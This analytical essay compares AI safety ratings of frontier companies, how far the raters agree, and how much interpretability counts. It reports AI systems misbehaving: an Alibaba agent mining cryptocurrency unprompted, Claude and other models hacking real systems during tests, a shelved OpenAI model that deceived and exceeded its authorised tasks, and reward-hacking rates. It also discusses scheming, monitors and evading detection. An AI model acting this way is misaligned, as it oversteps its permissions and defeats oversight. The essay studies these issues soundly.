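Researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point gave 27 models one question at a time, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Ordinary users rephrase a refused request within minutes, so the researchers call all their figures lower bounds. Models may also behave better when they detect a test.

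Other harms don't fit a benchmark question. A lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot over months of conversation without any single reply looking dangerous. This is one reason to include an indicator on actual incidents.

### Policies and incidents

The fine-tuning indicator covers whether customers can train away a model's safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models with no protection against this. Mistral told Axios that open weights let businesses build in the safety controls they need. This helps a hospital or bank with its own engineers, but it also lets criminals remove controls. Releasing the weights also counts in a company's favour on the privacy indicator.

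For watermarking, the Institute looks for hidden marks that identify AI-generated text and images. Google DeepMind's system slightly alters the model's choice of words to create a pattern that a detector can recognise. OpenAI has developed a text watermark but not adopted it, partly because of concerns that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers. The three Chinese companies get a "Yes" only because national rules require labels.

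Major incidents brought down the grades of several companies with good benchmark results. Lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Google of contributing to users' deaths. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old in Canada who later killed eight people. Its employees had reportedly recommended telling the police, but the company didn't. Alibaba reported that an agent in training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Reviewers gave Alibaba credit for dealing with it properly.

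Comparing companies on such a record is hard because a popular product has more opportunities to cause harm. If two chatbots each had one serious incident per 100 million users, the one with 800 million users would have about eight incidents, and the one with 20 million would probably have none. The Institute doesn't adjust for this. Some entries also aren't about model behaviour, such as Mistral's, which concerns hackers who stole its source code.

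Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised its reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied, but credited it for refusing to support domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They did not explicitly weigh military work for Mistral, which gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence and whose chief executive says decisions about use are "not our business". The indicator would be fairer if reviewers weighed military work for every company.

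### A tracker that rates only models

The tracker in iAfrica's report of 2 December 2026 is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded the company, which tests models with automated attacks and a community of more than 23,000 people who try to break them. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) said it had developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. It publishes the results for anyone to reuse.

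The tracker reports only outcomes. For the benchmark on reward hacking, Gray Swan put models in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

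A customer choosing a model in December 2026 would learn more from these results than from OpenAI's C in Current Harms, which reviewers based partly on tests of GPT-5.5. Gray Swan can also test models from companies that the Index doesn't grade, such as Moonshot. But its 0.8% rate for Astra doesn't help readers judge whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the rate had been 8%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes another project that assesses only models. It ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards reliably.

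Gray Swan isn't a complete outsider, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says that it pays for the public ones itself, keeps full editorial control and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It is also only partly independent of the Index. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists HarmBench among the company's own work, and its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* credits its team with Agent Red Teaming. If the tracker and the Index agree about a model, that may be partly because the same researchers designed some of the tests.

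## Do the raters agree, and do ratings match how companies behave?

The AI Safety Index overlaps with Gray Swan's work and also draws on SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and nearly every rater reads the same system cards and policies. Agreement among the raters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Companies' behavior after they receive their grades is a more independent check, although outsiders see only part of it.

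### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard from scratch in May 2025. It lists actions that companies could take against extreme risks and groups them into seven categories. He weights both by how much they currently matter for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. These are the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) gave five companies as of 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
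|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
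| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Microsoft also scored 3%, and DeepSeek 1%.

A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while working around safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to be able to catch a scheming model, and to use a model safely when they can't rule out scheming. No company scored above 8% in this category, although it has the second-largest weight.

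Most of Anthropic's 27 points come from risk assessment and research. Its 44% for risk assessment is worth 0.27 × 44, or 11.9 points, and its 68% for research is worth 9.5, for a total of 21.4. Anthropic therefore led the table despite being almost unprepared for scheming or for the theft of its models by a foreign intelligence service.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. The percentages are useful for finding where companies differ, but Anthropic's 27% is the share of one person's wish list that it had fulfilled, weighted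 by that person's judgment, and not an estimate of how safe the company is.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying he might return to it or hand it to someone else. The scorecard is now a historical record, because the companies have since replaced their models and rewritten many of their policies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the newest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular thing. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result.

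The index covers much more than safety. Twenty indicators concern training data, and three concern the energy, carbon emissions and water involved in training. Only ten are in the groups on a model's risks and the measures against them, though several others, such as those on whistleblowers and security incidents, also concern safety. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it gives little indication of whether IBM could handle a dangerous model.

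The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Scores probably fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

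Mistral has complained that the AI Safety Index doesn't suit developers of open-weight models. The transparency index doesn't seem to be biased against openness, since developers of open models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, yet Mistral still finished in the bottom three. Two raters with different aims both found that Mistral publishes very little.

### How closely the orders match

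All four projects have scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (or Google as a whole), xAI and Meta. This table ranks the five companies against one another, using the December 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, SaferAI's study of safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's scores from July 2025.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index |
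|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To compare the AI Safety Index with SaferAI, take the difference between each company's two ranks and square it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no difference. Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place, which gives 1 and 1, and Meta differs by two places, which gives 4. The squares add up to 6. With *n* companies and a sum of squares *S*, the correlation is

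1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

This figure is weak evidence of agreement, even though it sounds high, because it covers only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would match the Index's order at least this well, so SaferAI would have had a 12% chance of doing as well by ranking them at random.

The correlation also depends on small differences in the scores. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Reversing either pair would raise the correlation to 0.9, and reversing both would make the orders identical. Meta did overtake xAI in the Index's July 2026 edition, so the correlation between that edition and SaferAI's older scores is 0.9.

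The AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.8 with both AI Lab Watch and the transparency index, and SaferAI has a correlation of 0.7 with both. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank the five companies in the same order, even though the first rates protection against catastrophe and the second rates disclosure, including on unrelated subjects such as water use. A likely explanation is that raters who work from public documents can give credit only for what a company publishes, so companies that publish more tend to score higher whatever the rating is meant to measure.

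That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, more than twice xAI's 14, but ranked below xAI in both AI Lab Watch and the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek probably publishes more about how it builds its models than about what might go wrong with them. The safety raters distinguish between these two kinds of disclosure, at least when the difference is that large.

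### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Researchers have studied the same problem in corporate sustainability ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six such ratings and found that the correlations between them averaged only 0.54. Differences in how raters judged the same subject (measurement) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which subjects they included (scope) for 38%, and differences in how much each subject counted (weight) for 6%.

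Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who attribute this mainly to the study's scope. They read only safety frameworks, while other raters also count model cards and safety research, where Google DeepMind has much more to show. They also found that Meta's framework made more explicit promises to work out how a model could cause a catastrophe and to monitor the model after release. Google DeepMind's framework used more discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

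The two raters disagree about the frameworks themselves, so scope doesn't fully explain why their ratings differ. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a C+ for Google DeepMind's framework and a D+ for Meta's, a difference of a full grade point, although its reviewers used SaferAI's four dimensions. The Institute would therefore have ranked Google DeepMind above Meta even if it had graded only frameworks. Google DeepMind was also ahead in the other five domains, by between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

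Most of this disagreement therefore comes from how the two raters measure. SaferAI scores the wording of individual promises, while the Institute's reviewers grade the framework as a whole and can consider whether they believe the company. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, with Google DeepMind at C and Meta at C-, and the reviewers praised Meta for "strong threat modeling", one of the strengths SaferAI had found.

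Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's general opinion of a company seemed to influence the company's scores on individual subjects. This could have happened to Meta. A reviewer who distrusts Meta because of its record on children's safety might read its framework less generously than the same text from Google DeepMind. But Meta may also have been weaker in all six domains. Publishing the individual grades would help to settle this, since readers could see whether the same reviewers marked Meta down in every domain.

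Weights make little difference here, as in the sustainability ratings. If AI Lab Watch weighted its seven categories equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, and Meta and xAI 4% each, which is almost the same order as with its actual weights. Whether scheming counts for 21% or 12% of a score therefore matters less than it seems, at least while the same companies lead in most categories.

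### Grok 4 and the missing model card

A fair test of a rating would use events that happened after the rating and that outsiders would have noticed even if the company had not disclosed them. Few events meet both conditions.

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 comes close, because anyone could see that the card was missing. SaferAI's score of 0 out of 5, nine months earlier, turned out to be a good guide to what xAI would do, but it was a rating of disclosure and the failure was also one of disclosure. The missing card shows that xAI didn't keep its promise to share evaluation results. It doesn't show that Grok 4 was dangerous or that xAI hadn't tested it.

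AI Lab Watch's scores for sharing information on risks fit the event less well. In the same month, xAI received 28%, more than twice Google DeepMind's 13%.

California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. The sum is small for a company that trains advanced models, and what counts as a violation is still unclear. But an official finding that a company had broken its framework would give raters better evidence than the framework alone does.

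### Models that broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported another incident, separate from these four.

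Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's models had hacked another company in July. These four companies have the four highest overall grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for that index in early June.

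Counts of known incidents are a poor way to compare companies, because they depend on how much each company tests and what it reports. Ranking companies by these counts would reverse the order at the top of the Index. Suppose Tarn Systems runs 1,000 hacking tests in a year, its models escape the test environment in four of them, and it reports all four. A competitor runs 100 tests, its models escape in two, and it reports neither. The public record shows four incidents for Tarn and none for the competitor, although the competitor's rate is 2% and Tarn's is 0.4%. A company that runs no such tests would have no incidents of this kind, and might find out what its model can do only after customers have it.

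Anthropic deserves credit for its disclosure, but the incidents still count against the companies, because the misconfiguration showed a lack of basic care and the models' behaviour was a failure of training. None of the Index's Risk Assessment indicators covers whether a company can keep a model contained during a test, so a company could improve its grade by running more ambitious tests with stronger models while making an accident more likely.

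The reviewers' comments were a better warning than the grades. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally, and it advised OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards. OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment, a C+, was among the highest and gave no sign of this concern.

### A shelved model

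OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

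OpenAI stopped a release it had planned for the following month, even though it had weakened its written pledge to pause. This is useful evidence because a rater can seldom tell from a document whether a company would really hold back a product. A low rating for the pledge would have been a poor predictor of what the company did.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers would love but that could help a few of them make a weapon. Outsiders don't know what standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, by how much, or who made the decision. If another company has never announced shelving a model, its models may have been good, its tests may have been weak, or it may have shelved one without saying so.

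### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

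Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but a company that wanted to silence critics would probably give much the same reason. Raters should take the dismissals into account without treating them as proven retaliation. Employees who believe the researchers will be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

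That also matters for Risk Assessment, where OpenAI earned much of its credit by giving outside testers access to its models. Testers depend on staff who can tell them where to look, so if staff are afraid to speak to METR, external testing is less informative than its inclusion in a system card suggests. The Index grades whistleblowing and external testing in separate domains, so its reviewers could easily miss the connection.

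The reviewers had already found in July 2026 that OpenAI's whistleblowing record didn't match its policy, and the dispute gives them more reason to weigh the record heavily.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously. Four of the five American companies were answering the Index's survey, and Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. Meta, the exception, answered the next survey. Anthropic promised in 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy and had done so by July 2026.

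The Future of Life Institute had requested these changes, so the Index plausibly contributed to them. But answering a survey and publishing an existing policy take little effort. In December 2025, the Institute also asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measurable danger thresholds, and in July 2026 it was still asking all three. It also repeated its advice to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on their approach to regulation. Ratings seem to have some influence on what companies disclose and much less on decisions that could prevent a product launch.

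The transparency index provides stronger evidence that ratings influence companies. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed new information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 indicators. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half their points from new information. Many of these disclosures were direct answers to the researchers' questions, so the index probably caused most of them.

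Bommasani and colleagues found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral had both prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the 2025 reports on them. A rating that relies on embarrassment is weaker when companies can decline to take part together, because a low score is less embarrassing when other companies also have one.

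Published safety frameworks are poor evidence that ratings influence companies. Meta and xAI both published or expanded theirs after receiving low grades, but the July 2026 Index links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. A company that is legally required to write a framework would have written one even without being graded.

Ratings also did not prevent the retreat from pause pledges. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and its overall score barely changed. Other improvements may have outweighed the decision, but an executive who looked at the grades would conclude that abandoning the pledge had not hurt Anthropic's rating.

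### Writing for the rater

A company can respond to a low grade by becoming safer or by producing better documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage strong commitments that companies make mainly for their reputations. This can happen without bad faith, because if a rater publishes a list of 65 criteria, the person drafting a company's next framework will naturally use it as a checklist.

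Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index fits this pattern, because it came mostly from disclosing and promising more. Its biggest gain was in Information Sharing, from D- to D+, and its framework grade rose from D+ to C-. Meta also ran more tests. Its grade fell in Current Harms, the domain closest to its products' effects on people.

The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle on transparency. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They also found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Open companies may be more willing to take part, but some of the difference probably comes from the effort a company puts into being rated.

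All of this evidence is circumstantial. A rater could test for the problem by keeping some indicators secret until after it had collected the evidence. Suppose that over a year a group of companies adopted 12 of 20 published practices but only 3 of 20 secret ones that were equally important and equally easy to adopt. That difference would show that the companies were responding to the list and not to a general concern for safety. If they adopted about 12 of each, the rater could be more confident that the grades reflected how careful the companies were.

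## How much of a rating rests on interpretability?

Interpretability has very little influence on a company's grade in the AI Safety Index. None of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition requires a finding about a model's internals. Companies can earn credit for publishing interpretability research, but they don't have to show that they use the results when deciding whether to release a model.

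### Where model internals appear in the Index

Most indicators concern documents, procedures or a model's outputs. The ones in this table are connected, often loosely, to a model's weights or activations.

| Indicator | Domain | Connection with model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety Research | Existential Safety | Interpretability papers count towards a company's total |
| Supporting External Safety Research | Existential Safety | Covers deeper model access for outside researchers |
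| Existential Safety Strategy | Existential Safety | The evidence includes plans for interpretability research |
| Dangerous Capability Evaluations | Risk Assessment | One listed test may involve altering activations |
| Elicitation | Risk Assessment | Testers may retrain a model to bring out its abilities |
| External testing before release | Risk Assessment | Covers how much access testers get |
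| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Covers protecting weights from theft and giving positive evidence of safety |
| Risk Governance | Safety Frameworks | The evidence mentions companies' interpretability teams |
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | Current Harms | Covers whether outsiders can retrain the weights |
| User Privacy | Current Harms | Covers whether customers can run the weights themselves |

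Several of these indicators concern only who can obtain or change the weights. Elicitation can involve changing the weights, because a developer has to train a helpful-only version of a model differently. But testers study that version's answers, so the evidence is still behavioural.

White-box results would most likely appear under Risk Assessment, because its indicators cover tests that companies ran. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers summaries of the tests on five flagship models. Nearly all of these tests measure what the model does, using questions, practical tasks, simulated conversations or attacks by human testers.

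One possible exception is a "realism-steering deception check", which the Institute lists among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Steering usually means adding a direction to a model's activations, as in the film-review example, so Anthropic may have changed how real a test seemed to the model and then looked for deception. The sheet includes no description of the method and no separate result. A reviewer who relied on it would have learned that Anthropic ran the check, but nothing about what happens inside Opus 4.7.

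OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reported tests of the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could use this text and how much GPT-5.5 could control it, since a model that can obscure its reasoning is harder to supervise. Google DeepMind measured how legible the text was. The model writes this text itself, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

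Outside testers got no closer to the models' internals. Beside its indicator on external testing, the Institute summarises the European code of practice, which mentions activations and gradients (how small changes to a model's numbers would change its output) as examples of what testers might receive. Companies reported more limited access. OpenAI and Meta offered a helpful-only or base version of the model through an API, and Google DeepMind offered an API with the safety filters switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute could read Opus 4.7's full chain of thought. The sheet doesn't record that any tester received activations, so testers probably couldn't have checked a company's claim about its model's internals.

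### Plans for looking inside models

The definition of Existential Safety Strategy comes closest to requiring evidence from inside a model. Under it, a company should be able to demonstrate that it would detect a misaligned system and reliably prevent it from escaping human control. If a misaligned model could appear aligned during testing, the company might have to inspect the model's internals to demonstrate this. But the definition does not specify a method. The Institute found no explicit public strategy for keeping AGI under control at any of the nine companies.

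It did find research plans. Anthropic named interpretability as one of six research areas in 2023, and in 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would focus instead on partial methods that prove useful, and judge them by their performance on measurable tasks.

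The grading scale limits how far a research plan alone can raise a company's grade. An A in Existential Safety requires "quantitative safeguards" as well as research plans, and the Institute found no company with a public plan that quantified the risk of losing control. The scale describes a C as general preparedness and a research focus, with limited technical or measurable safeguards. A reviewer who followed the scale closely would therefore find it hard to give a company more than a C for excellent interpretability research that hadn't yet led to any safeguards.

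The domain also has an indicator called Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, where "internal" refers to a company's own use of its models. The evidence covers monitoring of text and logs. OpenAI, for example, has one model read the whole record of what its coding agents do, including their chains of thought, and alert staff to suspicious actions. Z.ai keeps logs of internal use for at least 30 days. The sheet includes no examples of companies monitoring activations. It also excludes research on monitoring unless the company has said something about using it in practice, so a paper on detecting deception from activations wouldn't count by itself.

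### Credit for publishing and credit for use

Interpretability most clearly affects the Technical AI Safety Research indicator, for which the Institute counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations behind a model's behaviour, is one eligible topic. Others include tests for dangerous abilities, methods of making a model forget harmful knowledge, and ways of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

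| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |

The other four companies have no publications on the list. The table given to reviewers doesn't divide the totals by topic, so it doesn't show how many of Anthropic's 46 publications are about interpretability. Two companies with the same total could have published very different amounts of interpretability research.

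The grades don't simply follow the number of publications. OpenAI received a slightly better grade than Google DeepMind despite having 12 fewer. Reviewers may have preferred OpenAI's work or given more weight to the other three indicators.

In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the original list, argues that researchers deserve most of the credit for safety research, rather than their employers. He thinks the value of a company's research mostly reflects whether good researchers want to work there. He also thinks a small company should get more credit than a large one for the same amount of work, but he found size too hard to measure. He mostly left out collaborations with outside groups, so a company that does much of its research jointly could look less active than it is.

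Counting papers also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. In a comment on *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, Stein-Perlman called the method crude because it ignores the quality of papers and can miss useful work that is never written up as one. Reviewers could judge quality by reading the publications, but the list has more than 120, and few reviewers are likely to have read them all.

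The bigger problem is that a count of publications doesn't show whether a company uses its research. Suppose Tarn Systems publishes 20 interpretability papers about an old model and never applies the methods to a new one. A competitor publishes no papers, but before each release it examines the new model's activations for signs of deception, and it once delayed a launch because of what it found. The competitor describes these checks in its system cards, but the Institute excludes system cards from the count, so Tarn has 20 publications and the competitor has none. The competitor might get some credit for its checks in Risk Assessment, but reviewers there don't have to treat them differently from another set of test questions.

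The indicator on support for outside researchers has a similar limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer researchers API credits, typically worth up to about $1,000. These are useful for behavioural research but not for studying a model's activations, because an API normally returns only the model's output. Both companies give deeper access only to selected testing partners. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, with interpretability among its priorities, and recipients "may" get access to the company's models and research infrastructure. The Institute also notes that open-weight releases by Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral amount to deep access in practice, but all three companies got an F in the domain.

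### How large the effect could be

Reviewers' weights are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much interpretability contributed to a grade. But they can set a limit on the contribution from Existential Safety, which contains most of the relevant evidence.

If the domain's four indicators are weighted equally, each accounts for a quarter of the domain's one-sixth share of the overall score, or about 4%. Dropping from an A to an F on Technical AI Safety Research alone would then lower a company's overall score by 0.17 points (4.0 ÷ 24). If interpretability made up a third of what the reviewer credited under that indicator, it would account for slightly more than 1% of the overall score.

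Equal weights may underestimate interpretability's contribution. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. The most generous assumption is that interpretability earned them all their points there. Anthropic's D+ is worth at least 1.3 points and less than 1.7, going by the apparent rule for converting scores to letters. Dividing by six gives 0.22 to 0.28 points of its overall score. Without those points, Anthropic's 2.66 would fall to about 2.4.

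| Company | Published score | Score with zero in Existential Safety | Overall grade with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.38–2.44 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.00–2.06 | C, or just possibly C- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.79–1.84 | C- |

Anthropic would keep its C+ and first place, even if OpenAI's score stayed at 2.28. Google DeepMind would drop from a C to a C-, but only because its published score is barely high enough for a C.

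Interpretability might also have helped Anthropic a little in Risk Assessment or Safety Frameworks. But even with no points for Existential Safety, Anthropic would keep its C+ unless it also lost at least half a grade point in one of those domains. A single steering check, left unexplained in the sheet, is very unlikely to have been worth that much.

Interpretability helps companies most in Existential Safety, the domain of the Index where they score lowest. It is also Anthropic's weakest domain, so removing it and averaging the other five would raise the company's overall score to about 2.9, a B-, whereas giving every company a zero in it would lower that score.

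### Interpretability in the other ratings

SaferAI's ratings could give a company credit for committing to interpretability work, but not for what that work discovers. Stelling and colleagues define assurance processes as those meant to provide positive evidence of safety when containment and usage controls aren't enough. One example is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

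Behavioural tests are a natural source of evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. Interpretability would probably help most with the argument about what a model is likely to attempt, because a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. But SaferAI scores only written promises, so a company that found and fixed a deceptive tendency inside a model would gain nothing in its rating unless its framework committed it to looking for such tendencies. Most frameworks make no such commitment, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe open research questions instead of safeguards against losing control.

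AI Lab Watch gives research more influence than the AI Safety Index does, so its ratings are more sensitive to a company's interpretability work. Its category for boosting safety research provided 9.5 of Anthropic's 27 points. If Anthropic alone lost all of those points, it would fall behind Google DeepMind's 21% and end up about level with OpenAI's 17%. Interpretability could account for much less than that full drop, since the category covers safety research in general.

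The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure and doesn't set out to cover interpretability.

### "Detection is not prevention"

One of the Index's reviewers argued at length that interpretability is inadequate as a main technical strategy for safety. According to the Institute, the reviewer gave three reasons: finding a problem doesn't prevent it, interpretability would find most problems but not all, and focusing on a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. The Institute included the criticism in its key findings and advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

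It isn't clear that any company relies on interpretability to this extent. Anthropic listed it as one of six research areas, and one of its researchers, Sam Bowman, has proposed continuous testing with several overlapping safety mechanisms. Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment has two lines of defence, one in the model and one in the systems around it. OpenAI's evidence is mostly about monitoring chains of thought. The argument is therefore more useful as a warning about what companies might come to rely on than as a description of current practice.

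Detecting a dangerous flaw doesn't prevent harm unless the company acts on it. Suppose Tarn Systems detects 60% of the dangerous flaws in its models before release, but fixes the flaw or cancels the release in only half of those cases. It then keeps 30% of the flaws from reaching the public. Better interpretability tools that raised detection to 90% would increase this to 45%, while a firm rule that made Tarn act on 95% of the flaws it already detects would increase it to 57%. This is a good reason to worry about the weakening of the pause pledges, because detection is less useful when companies haven't promised to act on what they find.

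But the same objection applies to almost everything in Risk Assessment, including hacking tests, which don't prevent cyberattacks, and bug bounties, which don't fix bugs. Still, OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra only because its tests had found a problem. If detection deserves credit when the evidence comes from a model's answers, there seems to be little reason to give it less when the evidence comes from the model's activations.

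Interpretability researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. Google DeepMind's team counts suppressing a model's awareness of its situation among the field's successes, but acknowledges that such successes rest on a very incomplete understanding of the models. These techniques are therefore promising for testing but a weak basis for a guarantee of safety.

Using a detector for prevention can also make it less reliable. If Tarn trains a model until the detector stops flagging it, the training may have removed the flaw, or it may have changed the activations so that the detector no longer recognises the flaw. OpenAI and Z.ai told the Institute that developers should be cautious about training away undesirable reasoning, because this could encourage deception. They were discussing models' written reasoning, but the same caution seems sensible for activations.

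The complaint that interpretability would find only "most" problems seems to refer to Amodei's goal for 2027. Finding most problems is not enough when a risk could kill millions of people. But no other method finds every problem either, and the benefit of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same ones. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous flaws and interpretability misses 30%, a company that uses both will miss only 6%, provided the failures are unrelated. If interpretability also misses every flaw that the tests miss, the company will still miss 20%. There is some reason to expect the two methods to miss different flaws, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its activations may still reveal this.

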